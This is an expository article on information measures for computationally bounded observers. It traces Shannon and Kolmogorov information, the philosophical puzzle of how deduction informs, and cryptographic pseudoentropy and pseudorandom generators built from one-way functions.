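# Information measures for computationally bounded observers, and limits on self-improvement

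## The classical rules that processing cannot add information, 1948 to 1974

Information theory is the mathematical study of how much a recipient can learn from a message, a measurement or a file. Claude Shannon, an engineer and mathematician at Bell Telephone Laboratories, founded its probabilistic branch in 1948. The algorithmic branch dates from the 1960s, when Ray Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin independently proposed measuring the information in an object by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Both branches include theorems that processing data cannot add information to it. By these theorems, the result of sorting a file, summarising it or running a year of calculation on it contains no more information than the original file and the processing program together.

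The theorems matter outside engineering because people have used them to set limits on what reasoning can achieve, including a claimed ceiling on how far a computer program could improve itself. They assume that the observer has unlimited time to compute, an assumption that Shannon and Kolmogorov both noticed and set aside. From 1982 on, researchers in cryptography and later in machine learning defined measures of information for observers with limited time, and a deterministic computation can raise several of these measures. The slogan "processing cannot add information" covers three separate rules, so it is easy to mistake which rule does not apply to a given measure.

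### Entropy and mutual information

Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, wanted a number for how uncertain a receiver is about a message before it arrives. He treated the message as a random variable X, which takes each value x with some probability p(x), and defined its entropy as

H(X) = Σ p(x) log₂ (1/p(x)).

An outcome of probability 1/2 counts for 1 bit, an outcome of probability 1/4 counts for 2 bits, and entropy is the average over outcomes. If one outcome is certain, the entropy is zero. Shannon gives the example of a source that emits the letters A, B, C and D with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. Its entropy is ½·1 + ¼·2 + ⅛·3 + ⅛·3 = 1¾ bits per letter. A plain two-digit code uses 2 binary digits per letter. The code that writes A as 0, B as 10, C as 110 and D as 111 uses 1¾ on average, which is the lowest average any code can achieve.

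Two variables have a joint entropy H(X,Y), and the conditional entropy H(Y|X) is the uncertainty about Y that remains, on average, for someone who knows X. The chain rule connects them:

H(X,Y) = H(X) + H(Y|X).

Shannon drew from it the inequality H(Y|X) ≤ H(Y): on average, knowing X never makes one less certain of Y. (A particular value of X can. A surprising test result may leave a doctor more puzzled than before.) The amount by which uncertainty falls is the mutual information,

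I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y),

and it comes out the same with X and Y exchanged.

Shannon used a noisy telegraph line to show why this is the right subtraction. The line carries 1,000 random binary digits a second and gets one in a hundred wrong. It transmits 919 bits a second, fewer than the 990 digits that arrive correctly, because the receiver does not know which digits are wrong. That uncertainty amounts to 0.081 bits per digit, which must be subtracted. If noise made the output independent of the input, half the digits would still be right by chance, so counting correct digits would give a rate of 500 bits a second for a line that transmits no information.

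### Two rules about random variables

Suppose a deterministic function f turns X into f(X). Then

H(f(X)) ≤ H(X).

Expanding the joint entropy of X and f(X) in both orders proves that H(f(X)) ≤ H(X). X determines f(X), so H(X, f(X)) = H(X). In the other order, H(X, f(X)) = H(f(X)) + H(X|f(X)), which is at least H(f(X)). For the four-letter source, a function that outputs 1 for A and 0 for any other letter reduces the entropy from 1¾ bits to 1 bit. Shannon proved a version of this result for what he called transducers, devices with a finite memory that turn one stream of symbols into another. The output of a transducer has at most the entropy of its input, and exactly as much if a second transducer can undo the first.

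This rule concerns randomness, and it does not hold for a device that flips its own coins. Appending ten fair coin flips to X raises the entropy by ten bits, although nobody has learned anything. Learning has to be defined relative to something to learn about.

Call that target W, and let X be the data. The data-processing inequality is

I(W; f(X)) ≤ I(W; X).

Its proof needs only the chain rule and Shannon's inequality. Since f(X) is redundant for someone who has X,

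H(W | X, f(X)) = H(W, X, f(X)) − H(X, f(X)) = H(W, X) − H(X) = H(W|X).

Replacing X with f(X) cannot reduce an observer's uncertainty about W, so H(W|X) ≤ H(W|f(X)). Subtracting both sides from H(W) gives I(W;f(X)) ≤ I(W;X). The inequality also holds for randomised processing. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim, 2026) gives the general form: if the output depends on the target only through the data, the output has at most as much mutual information with the target as the data does. The ten coin flips that raised the entropy therefore add no information about W.

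On the noisy telegraph line, this means that no filter at the receiving end can raise the rate above 919 bits a second, but more data can. Shannon imagined an observer who sees both ends of the line and sends corrections over a second channel. He proved that this channel needs a capacity of 81 bits a second, the missing amount, to remove all but an arbitrarily small fraction of the errors.

### A rule about single objects

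Entropy is a property of a source and its probabilities. In *Three Approaches to the Quantitative Definition of Information*, first printed in Russian in 1965, Kolmogorov (1968) asked how much information *War and Peace* contains, and doubted that anyone could sensibly place the novel in a set of "possible novels" with a probability for each. He instead measured the information in the individual object. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string x is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x. Changing the programming language changes K(x) by at most a constant that does not depend on x, because a program in one language can include a translator for another. Kolmogorov guessed that the difference between reasonable languages would be hundreds of bits, which is small compared with the length of a novel.

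A program that prints the million-digit string 0101… needs to contain only the pattern 01, an instruction to repeat it, and the number 500,000, which takes 19 bits to write. The results of a million coin flips almost certainly have no description much shorter than themselves, because there are far fewer short programs than there are strings of that length. At most one string in 1,024 has a program ten or more bits shorter than the string. No general procedure computes K(x), the length of the shortest program that outputs x, so in practice one can only bound it from above by exhibiting a program that outputs x.

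Shannon entropy and Kolmogorov complexity agree on average under suitable conditions, but they can differ greatly for a particular message. Grünwald and Vitányi (2010), in *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity*, point out that a source with only two possible messages has an entropy of at most 1 bit, even though each message can be arbitrarily complex.

For complexity, the rule against gain by processing is

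K(f(x)) ≤ K(x) + K(f) + c.

The proof joins the shortest program for x to the shortest program for f, and the constant c covers the length of the instruction that feeds the output of the first into the second. This rule concerns description length, and it is looser than the other two because the output's description can be longer than the input's by the whole length of f. For example, a function with the text of *War and Peace* in its code produces the novel from an empty input. The rule can therefore exclude a claimed gain only when f is short compared with that gain.

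Mutual information can also be defined from complexity, as I(x:y) = K(x) + K(y) − K(x,y), the length saved by describing two strings together. Levin (1974), in *Laws of Information Conservation (Nongrowth)*, redefined Kolmogorov's quantity of information so that neither random nor computable processing could increase it. That paper stated the inequalities for infinite sequences without proofs, which Vereshchagin (2019) supplied in *Proofs of conservation inequalities for Levin's notion of mutual information of 1974*. For finite objects, Levin's *Randomness Conservation Inequalities; Information and Independence in Mathematical Theories* (1984) proved that I(f(x):y) exceeds I(x:y) by at most a constant for any fixed computable f. Levin explained the result by saying that "torturing an uninformed witness cannot give information about the crime". This is the data-processing inequality for individual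 strings, with y as the target.

A disc holding a million coin flips recorded last year illustrates the difference between entropy, complexity and mutual information. For a person with a copy of the disc, its entropy is zero because they have no uncertainty about its contents. Its complexity is still about a million bits, and its mutual information with tomorrow's weather is zero. A later measure that "rises" under computation may track apparent randomness, knowledge about a target or description length, and any of these can rise without the others.

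### An encrypted message

None of these definitions limits computation time. H(W|X) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who has worked out every consequence of X, and the program behind K(x) may run for longer than the age of the universe.

Encryption shows how much this leaves out. Let M be a message with 1,000,000 bits of entropy, and let C be the ciphertext that a standard cipher produces from M with a random key of 128 bits. Anyone who has both C and the key can recover M. The uncertainty about M given C is therefore at most the uncertainty about the key, H(M|C) ≤ 128, and so

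I(M;C) ≥ 999,872 bits.

For ordinary text, even the last 128 bits of uncertainty disappear. Shannon estimated that English is about 50% redundant, meaning that the structure of the language determines roughly half of any text. Because of this redundancy, only one key decrypts a long ciphertext into prose rather than gibberish, so the ciphertext has full mutual information with the plaintext. By Shannon's measure, an eavesdropper who has intercepted C already knows the message. But if the cipher has no weakness, the eavesdropper must search among 2¹²⁸ keys to read it, which would take about 10¹⁹ years at a trillion keys a second.

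The example depends on the key being short. If the key is random, as long as the message, and used only once, every message is equally compatible with the ciphertext, so the mutual information is zero and no amount of computing helps. Shannon's measure distinguishes this case from the 128-bit cipher, although the two look alike to an eavesdropper with a real computer.

In a classified report on cryptography, Shannon (1945) distinguished "theoretical secrecy", which concerns whether an enemy with unlimited time could solve a system, from "practical secrecy", where a solution exists but the designer tries to make it hard to find. Diffie (2015) describes that report as the root of both the 1948 paper and Shannon's published work on secrecy a year later, so the distinction predates the publication of information theory. The 1948 paper makes a similar distinction in a remark about π. A machine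 that prints the digits of π has zero entropy, and strictly no channel is needed to transmit them, since the receiver could build a second machine to compute them. Shannon wrote that this "may be impractical", in which case one may prefer to treat the digits as random, at about 3.3 bits each. The information assigned to each digit therefore depends on what the receiver can compute in practice.

Similar examples exist for the other two rules. A program can stretch a 128-bit random seed into a million bits. These bits have at most 128 bits of entropy, but if the program is a good pseudorandom generator, no fast test can tell the output from a million coin flips. As for complexity, a short program for a one-to-one function f gives a short program for its inverse, which runs f on every possible input until the right output appears. Encrypting and codebreaking are therefore equally simple in Kolmogorov's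 theory. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) note in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that K(f) and K(f⁻¹) differ by at most a constant, but that this no longer holds when the observer has a time limit.

Kolmogorov's definition ignored computation time, which he called "one important disadvantage". He wrote that some objects with very short programs could be restored from them only by computations "of a thoroughly unreal duration". He said he would study the matter elsewhere, but he never published that study.

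### Terms for limited computation

The vocabulary for such a study came mostly from complexity theory and cryptography. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if the number of steps it takes on an input of n bits stays below some fixed power of n. For n = 1,000, an algorithm that takes n³ steps needs a billion, which a computer can handle easily, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps needs a number with 302 digits. Theorists use "efficient" to mean polynomial time, usually with coin flips allowed. This convention is crude, since an algorithm that takes n¹⁰⁰ steps counts as efficient, but it does not depend on the make of computer.

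Because an efficient algorithm can always guess, cryptographers require only that an attack's chance of success, or its advantage over blind guessing, be negligible. A quantity is negligible if, as the key length k grows, it eventually falls below 1/kᶜ for every constant c. For example, 2⁻ᵏ is negligible but 1/k¹⁰ is not.

Two distributions X and Y are computationally indistinguishable if, for every efficient test D that outputs 0 or 1, the difference

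| Pr[D(X) = 1] − Pr[D(Y) = 1] |

is negligible. The definition is about tests and leaves the distributions themselves free to be very unlike. The million bits stretched from a 128-bit seed can take at most 2¹²⁸ values out of 2^1,000,000, and a test with unlimited time would catch nearly every truly random string by checking it against the list. Andrew Yao showed in 1982 that for bit strings indistinguishability from coin flips amounts to unpredictability: no efficient algorithm, shown the bits so far, guesses the next one with a chance better than one half by more than a negligible amount.

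A one-way function is easy to compute and hard to invert. In the definition that Finzi and colleagues use, an efficient algorithm given f(x) for a uniformly random input x has only a negligible chance of finding any input that f maps to the same output. The usual candidate is multiplying two large primes, whose inverse is factoring. If f is also one-to-one, f(X) determines X, so their mutual information equals the full entropy of X, as with the ciphertext. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist. A proof would also show that P differs from NP, meaning that a computer can quickly check solutions to some problems it cannot quickly solve, and that question has been open since the 1970s. Most of the results on bounded observers that follow from cryptography assume that one-way functions exist, which nearly all cryptographers believe.

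Time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity Kᵗ(x) is the length of the shortest program that outputs x in at most t steps. As t grows, it falls to K(x), the length of the shortest program with no time limit. *Kolmogorov's Last Discovery?* (Semenov, Shen and Vereshchagin, 2023) proves that the fall can be nearly total. For any computable time limit t(n), let x be the first string of length n, in alphabetical order, that no program shorter than n bits prints within t(n) steps. Such a string exists because there are fewer programs shorter than n bits than strings of length n. Its time-bounded complexity is at least n. But without the time limit, a program can find x by running every program shorter than n bits for t(n) steps and taking the first string of length n that none of them printed. This program needs to be given only n, so K(x) is at most about log₂ n plus a constant. For n = 1,000,000, that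 is about 20 bits plus a constant, compared with a time-bounded complexity of at least a million bits.

The string in that proof is artificial. Leonard Adleman gave a more natural example in 1979, which Semenov and colleagues retell. The number 2¹³⁶ + 1 has a short description and is easy to write out, while a random number of that size has no short description. The phrase "the largest prime factor of 2¹³⁶ + 1" is also a short description, but in 1979 getting the digits from it took a hard factorisation. Present-day software factors the 41-digit number 2¹³⁶ + 1 in seconds, so observers who once could not use that description now can.

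Kᵗ is awkward to work with because it depends on the model of computer, since one step on one machine may take several on another, and because attempts to prove things about it soon run into the P versus NP question. Levin's 1984 proof of non-growth relies on a version of Shannon's chain rule for K. Luc Longpré and Sarah Mocas showed in 1993 that the time-bounded version of this rule fails if one-way functions exist. Their result removes the usual argument that processing cannot increase information when time is short, but it does not prove that processing can increase it.

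A time limit also does not make every random-looking string complex. The million bits stretched from a seed have a Kᵗ of little more than 128, because the seed and the generator together form a short, fast description. An observer who lacks the seed cannot use that description. Levin's variant, Kt, adds the logarithm of the running time to the length of the program, so it penalizes slow programs instead of excluding them. It still assigns a low value to a string with a short, fast description that nobody can find.

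### Gains that the rules do not record

The classical rules have strange implications for machine learning practice. Developers train language models on synthetic data, text that another model wrote, and the trained models often improve. By the data-processing inequality, such text can hold no more information about the world than the first model got from its own data and instructions. The inequality allows for part of the improvement, since the first model may have been trained on data that the second was not. Improvement is harder to explain when there is no outside source of data. Finzi and colleagues give the example of AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength at board games by playing against itself, without learning from human games. The rules of the game and the training algorithm are both short. If the random numbers used in training come from a short seed, then by the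 complexity rule the finished network, despite its size, has a description hardly longer than the rules, algorithm and seed together. Finzi and colleagues reasonably think that anyone who concludes from this that AlphaZero learned next to nothing has missed something.

Zenil and colleagues offer a way to reconcile the theorems with the observation. They argue that conservation limits how much information is available, and a finite procedure determines how much of it becomes accessible. This view is consistent with every proof above and fits the encrypted message exactly. It does not yet provide a method or units for measuring what AlphaZero gained.

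Mathematicians faced the same difficulty long before computers existed. A short program can list every consequence of a set of axioms, so the list has low Kolmogorov complexity and contains nothing that the axioms did not already imply. Yet mathematicians spend years finding out whether a particular statement is on the list.

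## Philosophers ask how deduction can inform, 1966 to 2009

Philosophers of logic found the same difficulty as the mathematicians in much smaller examples. Suppose a detective knows that a burglar came in by the door or the window, that the alarm rang if he used the door, and that it rang if he used the window. It follows that the alarm rang, but on the standard philosophical account of information, the detective learns nothing by drawing this conclusion.

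That account goes back to 1952, when the philosophers Yehoshua Bar-Hillel and Rudolf Carnap proposed that a statement carries more information the less probable it is. D'Agostino and Floridi (2009), in *The enduring scandal of deduction*, write the measure in bits as

INF(P) = log₂ (1/Pr(P)),

where Pr(P) is the probability of the statement P before any evidence. This is the quantity that Shannon's entropy averages.

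Door, window and alarm are three yes-or-no facts, so they combine in eight ways. Three of these fit what the detective knows, since the alarm must have rung and the burglar must have used the door, the window or both. If all eight are equally probable, the premises together carry log₂(8/3), or about 1.4 bits. The conclusion is true in four combinations, so it carries 1 bit by itself. But the premises already exclude the other four, so the conclusion adds no information to them. The same holds for every valid deduction, because the conclusion is true whenever all the premises are.

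According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Information*, Bar-Hillel and Carnap held that their theory did not cover what people gain from deduction, which they called psychological information, and they did not infer that deduction is useless. Carl Hempel had similarly argued in 1945 that Pythagoras' theorem may surprise a student but asserts nothing beyond the postulates of geometry. The Finnish logician Jaakko Hintikka found this unsatisfactory and called it a "scandal of deduction". If proofs give no new information, he asked, "what point would there otherwise be to logic and mathematics?"

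Deduction can be hard for machines too, although the word "psychological" suggests a human weakness. A machine can settle the burglary by listing all eight combinations, but with 300 yes-or-no facts the list would have more rows than the observable universe has atoms.

### Surface information and depth information

Hintikka started from Kant's distinction between analysing what one already has and adding to it. In work published from 1966 on, he argued that a deduction goes beyond analysis when it introduces new individuals, much as a geometer draws an extra line to complete a proof. Larese (2023), in *Hintikka's conception of syntheticity as the introduction of new individuals*, reconstructs how he made this idea precise.

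The depth of a sentence is the largest number of quantifiers, words such as "everyone" and "someone", nested inside one another. "Someone sings" has depth 1 and "everyone admires someone" has depth 2. A constituent of depth d is the fullest description of a possible world that d layers of quantifiers allow. If singing is the only property considered, there are three constituents of depth 1 for worlds with people in them: everyone sings, nobody sings, or some people sing and others do not. Any sentence of depth d is equivalent to one or more constituents joined by "or", so one can measure its information by the constituents it excludes.

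All three singing worlds are possible, but once a language includes relations such as "admires", some constituents contradict themselves. In a trivially inconsistent constituent, the contradiction is obvious, as when someone admires a second person but nobody has an admirer. Other contradictions appear only when one considers more individuals together.

A tiled floor shows how a contradiction can go unnoticed in this way. Each tile is red, green or blue. The tile to the right of a red one must be green, to the right of green must be blue, and to the right of blue must be red. The tile above a red one must be green, above green must be red, and above blue must be blue. Someone who checks the tiles in pairs finds nothing wrong, because every colour has a permitted neighbour in each direction. However, going right from a red tile leads to green, and going up from there leads to red. Going up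 first also leads to green, but going right from there leads to blue. Both routes end at the same tile, which cannot be both red and blue. Starting from green or blue leads to a similar conflict, so nobody can lay even a two-by-two square.

Other sets of tiles fail only on much larger patches. If a set cannot cover an infinite floor, there is some finite patch it cannot cover, but Robert Berger proved in 1966 that no general procedure can decide which sets fail. Hintikka's constituents are similar. Larese explains that for every inconsistent constituent of depth d, there is a number e such that all its expansions to depth d + e are trivially inconsistent. No general method can find e in advance, because such a method would also decide which sentences of first-order logic, the logic of quantifiers and relations, are valid. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no method can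 do this.

In *Surface Information and Depth Information* (1970), Hintikka built two measures on these descriptions. He later explained in *Complexity of information extraction in logical semantics* that surface information takes into account merely apparent possibilities, which only inference can remove, while depth information leaves them out. A proof therefore does not change depth information, but surface information changes as the reasoner goes to greater depths and strikes out constituents that turn out to be contradictory.

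In a simplified example, suppose 16 descriptions of equal weight look possible and a premise allows eight of them, so its surface information is 1 bit. If deduction then shows that six of those eight are contradictory, ten descriptions remain and the premise allows two of them, so its surface information rises to log₂ 5, or 2.3 bits. Its depth information was 2.3 bits from the start. The rise depends on which descriptions are contradictory. If all six had been among those the premise already excluded, it would now allow eight of the remaining ten, and its surface information would have fallen to 0.3 bits.

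Hintikka objected to Carnap's measure partly on practical grounds, writing that measures which are "not effectively calculable are well-nigh absurd". Depth information cannot be effectively calculated, because that would require finding every hidden contradiction. Surface information at a fixed depth can be, but only in principle. Suppose a language's only relation is "admires". At depth 2, a kind of person depends on whether they admire themselves and on which of eight sorts of other people exist. There are eight sorts because each other person is classified by whether they admire the first person, whether the first person admires them, and whether they admire themselves. That makes 2 × 2⁸ = 512 kinds of person. A constituent lists the kinds that exist, so there are 2⁵¹² constituents, a number with 155 digits, for sentences no more complicated than "everyone admires someone".

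Depth may also undercount the individuals a reasoner must consider. Larese's example has the form "someone sings and someone dances". Its quantifiers are not nested, so its depth is 1, but the singer and the dancer may be different people, and understanding the sentence requires allowing for two.

The most serious objection to Hintikka's measure is that it covers too few deductions. Statements about single properties, and statements joined only by "and", "or", "not" and "if", produce no hidden contradictions of his kind, so the measure gives a gain of zero for every deduction among them, including the detective's. *The Scandal of Deduction* (Sequoiah-Grayson, 2008) reconstructed the theory in detail and concluded, mainly for this reason, that it fails as a measure of what deduction yields.

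### Depth-bounded logics

D'Agostino and Floridi turned to propositional logic, which deals with whole statements and the words that join them. Hintikka had held that its inferences carry no information. Propositional logic is decidable, since a truth table settles any question in it, and he took this as a sign that its inferences are trivial. But Stephen Cook proved in 1971 that a fast procedure for recognising the logical truths of propositional logic would give fast procedures for many other problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. Unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time procedure exists. D'Agostino and Floridi therefore repeated Hintikka's complaint about Carnap but replaced "effectively" calculable with "feasibly" calculable, which made the complaint apply to Hintikka too.

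The argument depends on the conjecture that P differs from NP, which most computer scientists believe. But it concerns propositional logic as a whole, and some inferences in that logic are easy. To grade individual inferences, D'Agostino and Floridi looked at the steps a reasoner has to take. If the detective knows that the burglar used the door or the window, and that he did not use the door, it follows at once from the meaning of "or" that he used the window. In the original puzzle, the detective does not know which one the burglar used. So the detective first supposes that the burglar used the door, and concludes that the alarm rang. The detective then supposes that the burglar did not use the door, so he must have used the window, and the alarm rang in this case too. Both suppositions lead to the same conclusion, so it holds without assuming either.

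D'Agostino and Floridi call such a supposition virtual information, because neither the premises nor the reasoner's knowledge includes it. In their system, an inference of depth 0 uses no virtual information, and an inference of depth k needs suppositions nested up to k levels deep, each about a simple statement such as "he used the door". The burglary inference has depth 1. Each level allows inferences that the level below does not, and together the levels make up classical propositional logic.

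D'Agostino and Floridi show that the time needed to check an inference at depth k is at most proportional to n²ᵏ⁺², where n is the total number of symbols in the premises and conclusion. This bound is polynomial for any fixed k, but it rises quickly with k. With 1,000 symbols and a billion steps a second, and ignoring constant factors, it is a thousandth of a second at depth 0, 17 minutes at depth 1 and 32 years at depth 2. *Semantic Information and the Trivialization of Logic* (D'Agostino, 2013) treats the perfect reasoner of classical logic as an ideal that real reasoners approach as their computing resources grow. D'Agostino and Larese (2023) extend the approach to first-order logic, the subject of Hintikka's original theory.

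Depth is usable for small cases, but it gives some odd results as a measure of informativeness. One of D'Agostino and Floridi's examples takes eleven steps to get from seven premises to a conclusion, yet it has depth 0 and counts as uninformative because it needs no suppositions. "It is raining or it is not raining" has depth 1, because a reasoner with no premises can prove it only by supposing each case in turn. By this measure, the truism is more informative than the eleven-step deduction, which most people would want to write down.

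Depth also doesn't measure how much the reasoner learns. Suppose the eavesdropper on the cipher with a 128-bit key knows enough of the message to determine the key. One can write the cipher's workings, the ciphertext and the known text as propositional premises, which together imply every remaining bit of the message. Nested assumptions about the values of the 128 key bits are enough to derive any of these message bits, so the depth is at most 128, whether the eavesdropper recovers a thousand unknown bits or a million.

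### Dynamic probability

I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked on codebreaking with Turing, proposed an approach that does give answers in bits. In a 1977 paper on computer chess and the measurement of knowledge, he discussed what he called dynamic probability, which changes through calculation or thought, without new evidence. With perfect play, every chess position is a win, a draw or a loss, so an observer with unlimited time would give each result a probability of 0 or 1. A player who cannot search to the end of the game has to use values in between and revise them while looking further ahead.

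Testing whether 1,000,001 is prime shows the same process numerically. About one in 14 numbers of that size is prime, so a reasonable probability before any calculation is 7%. The number is odd, which doubles the probability to 14%. It is not divisible by 3 or 5, which raises it to 27%. Once the reasoner has found that none of the 25 primes below 100 divides it, the probability is about 60%. The next prime is 101, and 101 × 9,901 = 1,000,001, so the probability drops to zero.

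By Shannon's formula, these probabilities give an uncertainty of 0.37 bits at the start, 0.97 bits after 25 divisions and zero after the 26th. Trial division reduces uncertainty on average for a number picked at random near a million, but the first 25 divisions of this number more than doubled the uncertainty, even though each was correct and useful.

Dynamic probability covers chess, arithmetic and the detective's inference, and it gives a number at every stage. But it conflicts with the usual axioms of probability, which require a probability of 0 for anything self-contradictory. "1,000,001 is prime" contradicts the rules of arithmetic, so the axioms require its probability to be 0 from the start, not 7%. A reasoner who uses dynamic probabilities can meet that requirement only for contradictions they have already found.

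The probability also depends on the reasoner and the method. Someone who notices that 1,000,001 is 100³ + 1 may remember that a³ + 1 is always divisible by a + 1, and so see immediately that 101 is a factor. For that person, the probability that 1,000,001 is prime falls from 7% to zero in one step. The idea of dynamic probability doesn't determine which of the two reasoners has the right intermediate probabilities.

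Scott Garrabrant and colleagues published a later formal account, logical induction, in 2016. Their algorithm assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them as it computes, so that no efficient betting strategy with limited losses can make unlimited profits against them. The algorithm is far too slow for practical use, and its guarantees concern long-run behaviour, so they do not determine the right probability for 1,000,001 after 25 divisions.

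## Pseudoentropy in cryptography, from 1982

Good's dynamic probabilities depend on which calculations a reasoner happens to try. Cryptographers cannot count on an opponent trying the wrong ones, so they define apparent randomness by what no efficient algorithm can detect. Two 1982 papers, one by Manuel Blum and Silvio Micali and the other by Andrew Yao, established this approach. It led to pseudoentropy, which measures in bits how random a source appears to an observer with limited time. A deterministic computation can raise pseudoentropy far above the real entropy.

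### Pseudorandom generators

Blum and Micali built a pseudorandom generator, which deterministically stretches a short random seed into bits that no efficient test can distinguish from coin flips. Their generator uses a prime p and a base g. It starts from a secret number x and repeatedly replaces x with the remainder of gˣ on division by p. At each step, it outputs 1 if x is in the lower half of the range from 1 to p − 1, and 0 otherwise. With p = 23, g = 5 and a starting value of 3, x takes the values 3, 10, 9, 11, 22, 1, 5, 20, and the output is 11110110.

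This small example is useless in practice, since the numbers return to 3 after 13 steps. For a prime with hundreds of digits, computing the remainder of gˣ is easy, but nobody knows a fast way for a conventional computer to find x from the result. Blum and Micali proved that any algorithm that could guess noticeably better than chance whether x is in the lower half could be turned into one that finds x. So someone who has one number in the sequence can compute every later number but cannot guess the bit that came just before. If the generator outputs its bits in reverse order, each bit is unpredictable from those already output.

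Yao showed that a string of unpredictable bits passes every efficient test. Suppose an efficient test accepts a generator's million-bit output one percentage point more often than it accepts a million coin flips. Consider mixed strings that start with i generated bits and continue with coin flips. As i goes from 0 to 1,000,000, the acceptance rate rises by one point, so for some i, adding one more generated bit must raise it by at least a millionth of a point. A predictor can use that difference to guess the bit correctly at least 50.000001% of the time. If no efficient predictor can do this well, no such test exists.

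The argument divides the test's advantage by the length of the string. Barak, Shaltiel and Wigderson (2003), in *Computational Analogues of Entropy*, point out that a designer must therefore make every bit extremely hard to predict, which requires a longer seed.

Practical generators usually rely on ciphers. AES, a standard cipher, uses a secret key to turn one 128-bit block into another. A generator can take a random 128-bit key as its seed and encrypt the numbers 0 through 7,812, which produces 7,813 blocks, or just over a million bits. The key determines all of them, so their real entropy is at most 128 bits. Levin, in *One Way Functions and Pseudorandom Generators*, observed that exposing such a string as non-random takes an unrealistic amount of time, for example to search through every seed.

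Some quick tests have a tiny advantage. Different numbers never encrypt to the same block, so a repeated block proves that the string did not come from AES, but the chance of any repeat among 7,813 truly random blocks is about 1 in 10³¹. No feasible published test does much better. To make such statements exact, cryptographers set a maximum size for the test, measured by the number of logic gates in a circuit that computes it, and a maximum advantage they will tolerate.

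### Pseudoentropy and hard-core bits

A good pseudorandom generator's output looks like coin flips, which have the most entropy possible for a string of that length. In *A Pseudorandom Generator from Any One-Way Function*, Håstad, Impagliazzo, Levin and Luby (1999) needed a measure for sources that look only partly random. They defined a random variable X as having pseudoentropy at least k if some random variable Y with entropy at least k is computationally indistinguishable from X. This measure is now called HILL entropy, after their initials.

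The million bits from the AES generator have a pseudoentropy of a million bits, if AES is as strong as it seems, because Y can be a million coin flips. If a program instead generates 500,000 bits and writes each one twice, the equal pairs make the output easy to tell from a million coin flips. But no efficient test can tell it from 500,000 coin flips each written twice, so its pseudoentropy is 500,000 bits. The real entropy is at most 128 bits in both cases. Shannon's rule that H(f(X)) ≤ H(X) therefore fails when pseudoentropy replaces entropy, even though the program adds no randomness.

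Pseudoentropy can also be conditional on something the observer already has. Let f be a one-way function that is also one-to-one, and let b be a bit that is easy to compute from x. The value f(x) determines x, and therefore b, so the conditional entropy H(b|f(x)) is zero. But for some choices of b, called hard-core bits, no efficient algorithm given f(x) can guess b much better than by tossing a coin. Such a bit has one bit of conditional pseudoentropy. In Blum and Micali's generator, a hard-core bit indicates whether x is in the lower half of its range.

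Goldreich and Levin, in *A Hard-Core Predicate for all One-Way Functions*, found a hard-core bit that works for any one-way function. It uses a public random string r as long as the input x. The bit b is 1 if x has an odd number of 1s in the positions where r has a 1, and 0 otherwise. For x = 1011 and r = 0110, those are the second and third positions, where x has 0 and 1, so b = 1.

An algorithm that always computed b from f(x) and r would invert f. With r = 1000 it would return the first bit of x, with r = 0100 the second, and so on. An algorithm that errs on somewhat fewer than a quarter of the strings r can also be used to invert f. We can find the third bit of x by running the algorithm on a random r and then on the same r with its third bit flipped. If both answers are right, they differ exactly when the third bit of x is 1. Both are right more than half the time, so a majority vote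 over many choices of r determines the bit. Goldreich and Levin proved a harder result, that x can be recovered from an algorithm that does only slightly better than chance.

### From any one-way function to a generator

If f maps the n-bit strings one-to-one onto themselves, it is easy to build a generator. The seed consists of x and r, 2n random bits in total, and the output consists of f(x), r and b, 2n + 1 bits that look random. Repeating the process on f(x) gives more bits. But many candidate one-way functions send several inputs to the same output, so f(x) may leave b undetermined. In that case, b looks random because it carries real randomness from the seed, and the output has no more apparent randomness than the seed did.

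Håstad and colleagues dealt with this by creating a gap between real and apparent entropy, repeating the construction many times, and extracting the result by hashing. The hash function is chosen at random, maps long strings to shorter ones, and rarely maps two given strings to the same output.

To create the gap, suppose that about 2ʲ inputs share the output f(x). Publishing roughly j hashed bits of x narrows these inputs to one, so b is no longer truly random. But b still looks random, because the hashed bits look almost random even to an observer who has f(x), and so give little help in inverting f. Since j can vary from output to output, and no efficient algorithm may be able to compute it, Håstad and colleagues chose the number of hashed bits at random. With too few, b may be truly random, and with too many, x may become easy to find. The number is about right with a probability of roughly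 1/n, so the average gap between pseudoentropy and entropy is about 1/n of a bit.

For n = 100, this gap is a hundredth of a bit, too small to use directly, but a million independent copies have a total gap of 10,000 bits. The improbability of the combined output, measured in bits, varies between runs, but this variation grows only with the square root of the number of copies. If it is about one bit for a single copy, it is about 1,000 bits for a million, well below the gap.

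For the last stage, suppose each copy takes m random bits as input, and its output has H bits of real entropy and H + 0.01 bits of pseudoentropy. Hashing the million outputs together gives nearly 1,000,000 × (H + 0.01) bits that look random. Each output accounts for only H of its copy's m input bits, so about m − H bits of unused randomness remain in each input, and a second hash extracts them. The total is about 1,000,000 × (m + 0.01) bits, or 10,000 more than went in, less some small losses. The output can also include the random bits that select the hash functions.

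This calculation requires the value of H. A designer who does not know it can build one generator for each plausible value, stretch each output far enough, and add the outputs bit by bit, counting 1 + 1 as 0. If any one of the outputs looks random and its seed is independent of the others, the sum looks random too.

The result shows that pseudorandom generators exist if and only if one-way functions do. One direction is easy to prove. A generator that stretches its seed sufficiently is itself a one-way function, because anyone who could recover seeds from outputs could distinguish the outputs from random strings. The construction of a generator from a one-way function is impractical, though. Holenstein's *Pseudorandom Generators from One-Way Functions* gives its seed length as on the order of n⁸ bits for a one-way function with n-bit inputs. For n = 128, ignoring constant factors, that is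 about 9 petabytes of random data. If the one-way function meets a stronger security requirement, Holenstein's construction needs only about n⁴ log² n bits, or 1.6 gigabytes by the same calculation.

Haitner, Reingold and Vadhan (2013), in *Efficiency Improvements in Constructing Pseudorandom Generators from One-Way Functions*, found a simpler and more efficient construction by measuring pseudoentropy one block at a time, each block given the ones before it. Salil Vadhan and Colin Jia Zheng then showed that a suitable source need only output f(x) followed by x. If f is one-to-one, the n bits of x have no real entropy given f(x), but a computationally bounded observer who reads them one by one sees apparent entropy on the order of log₂ n bits in total, compared with 1/n of a bit in the original construction.

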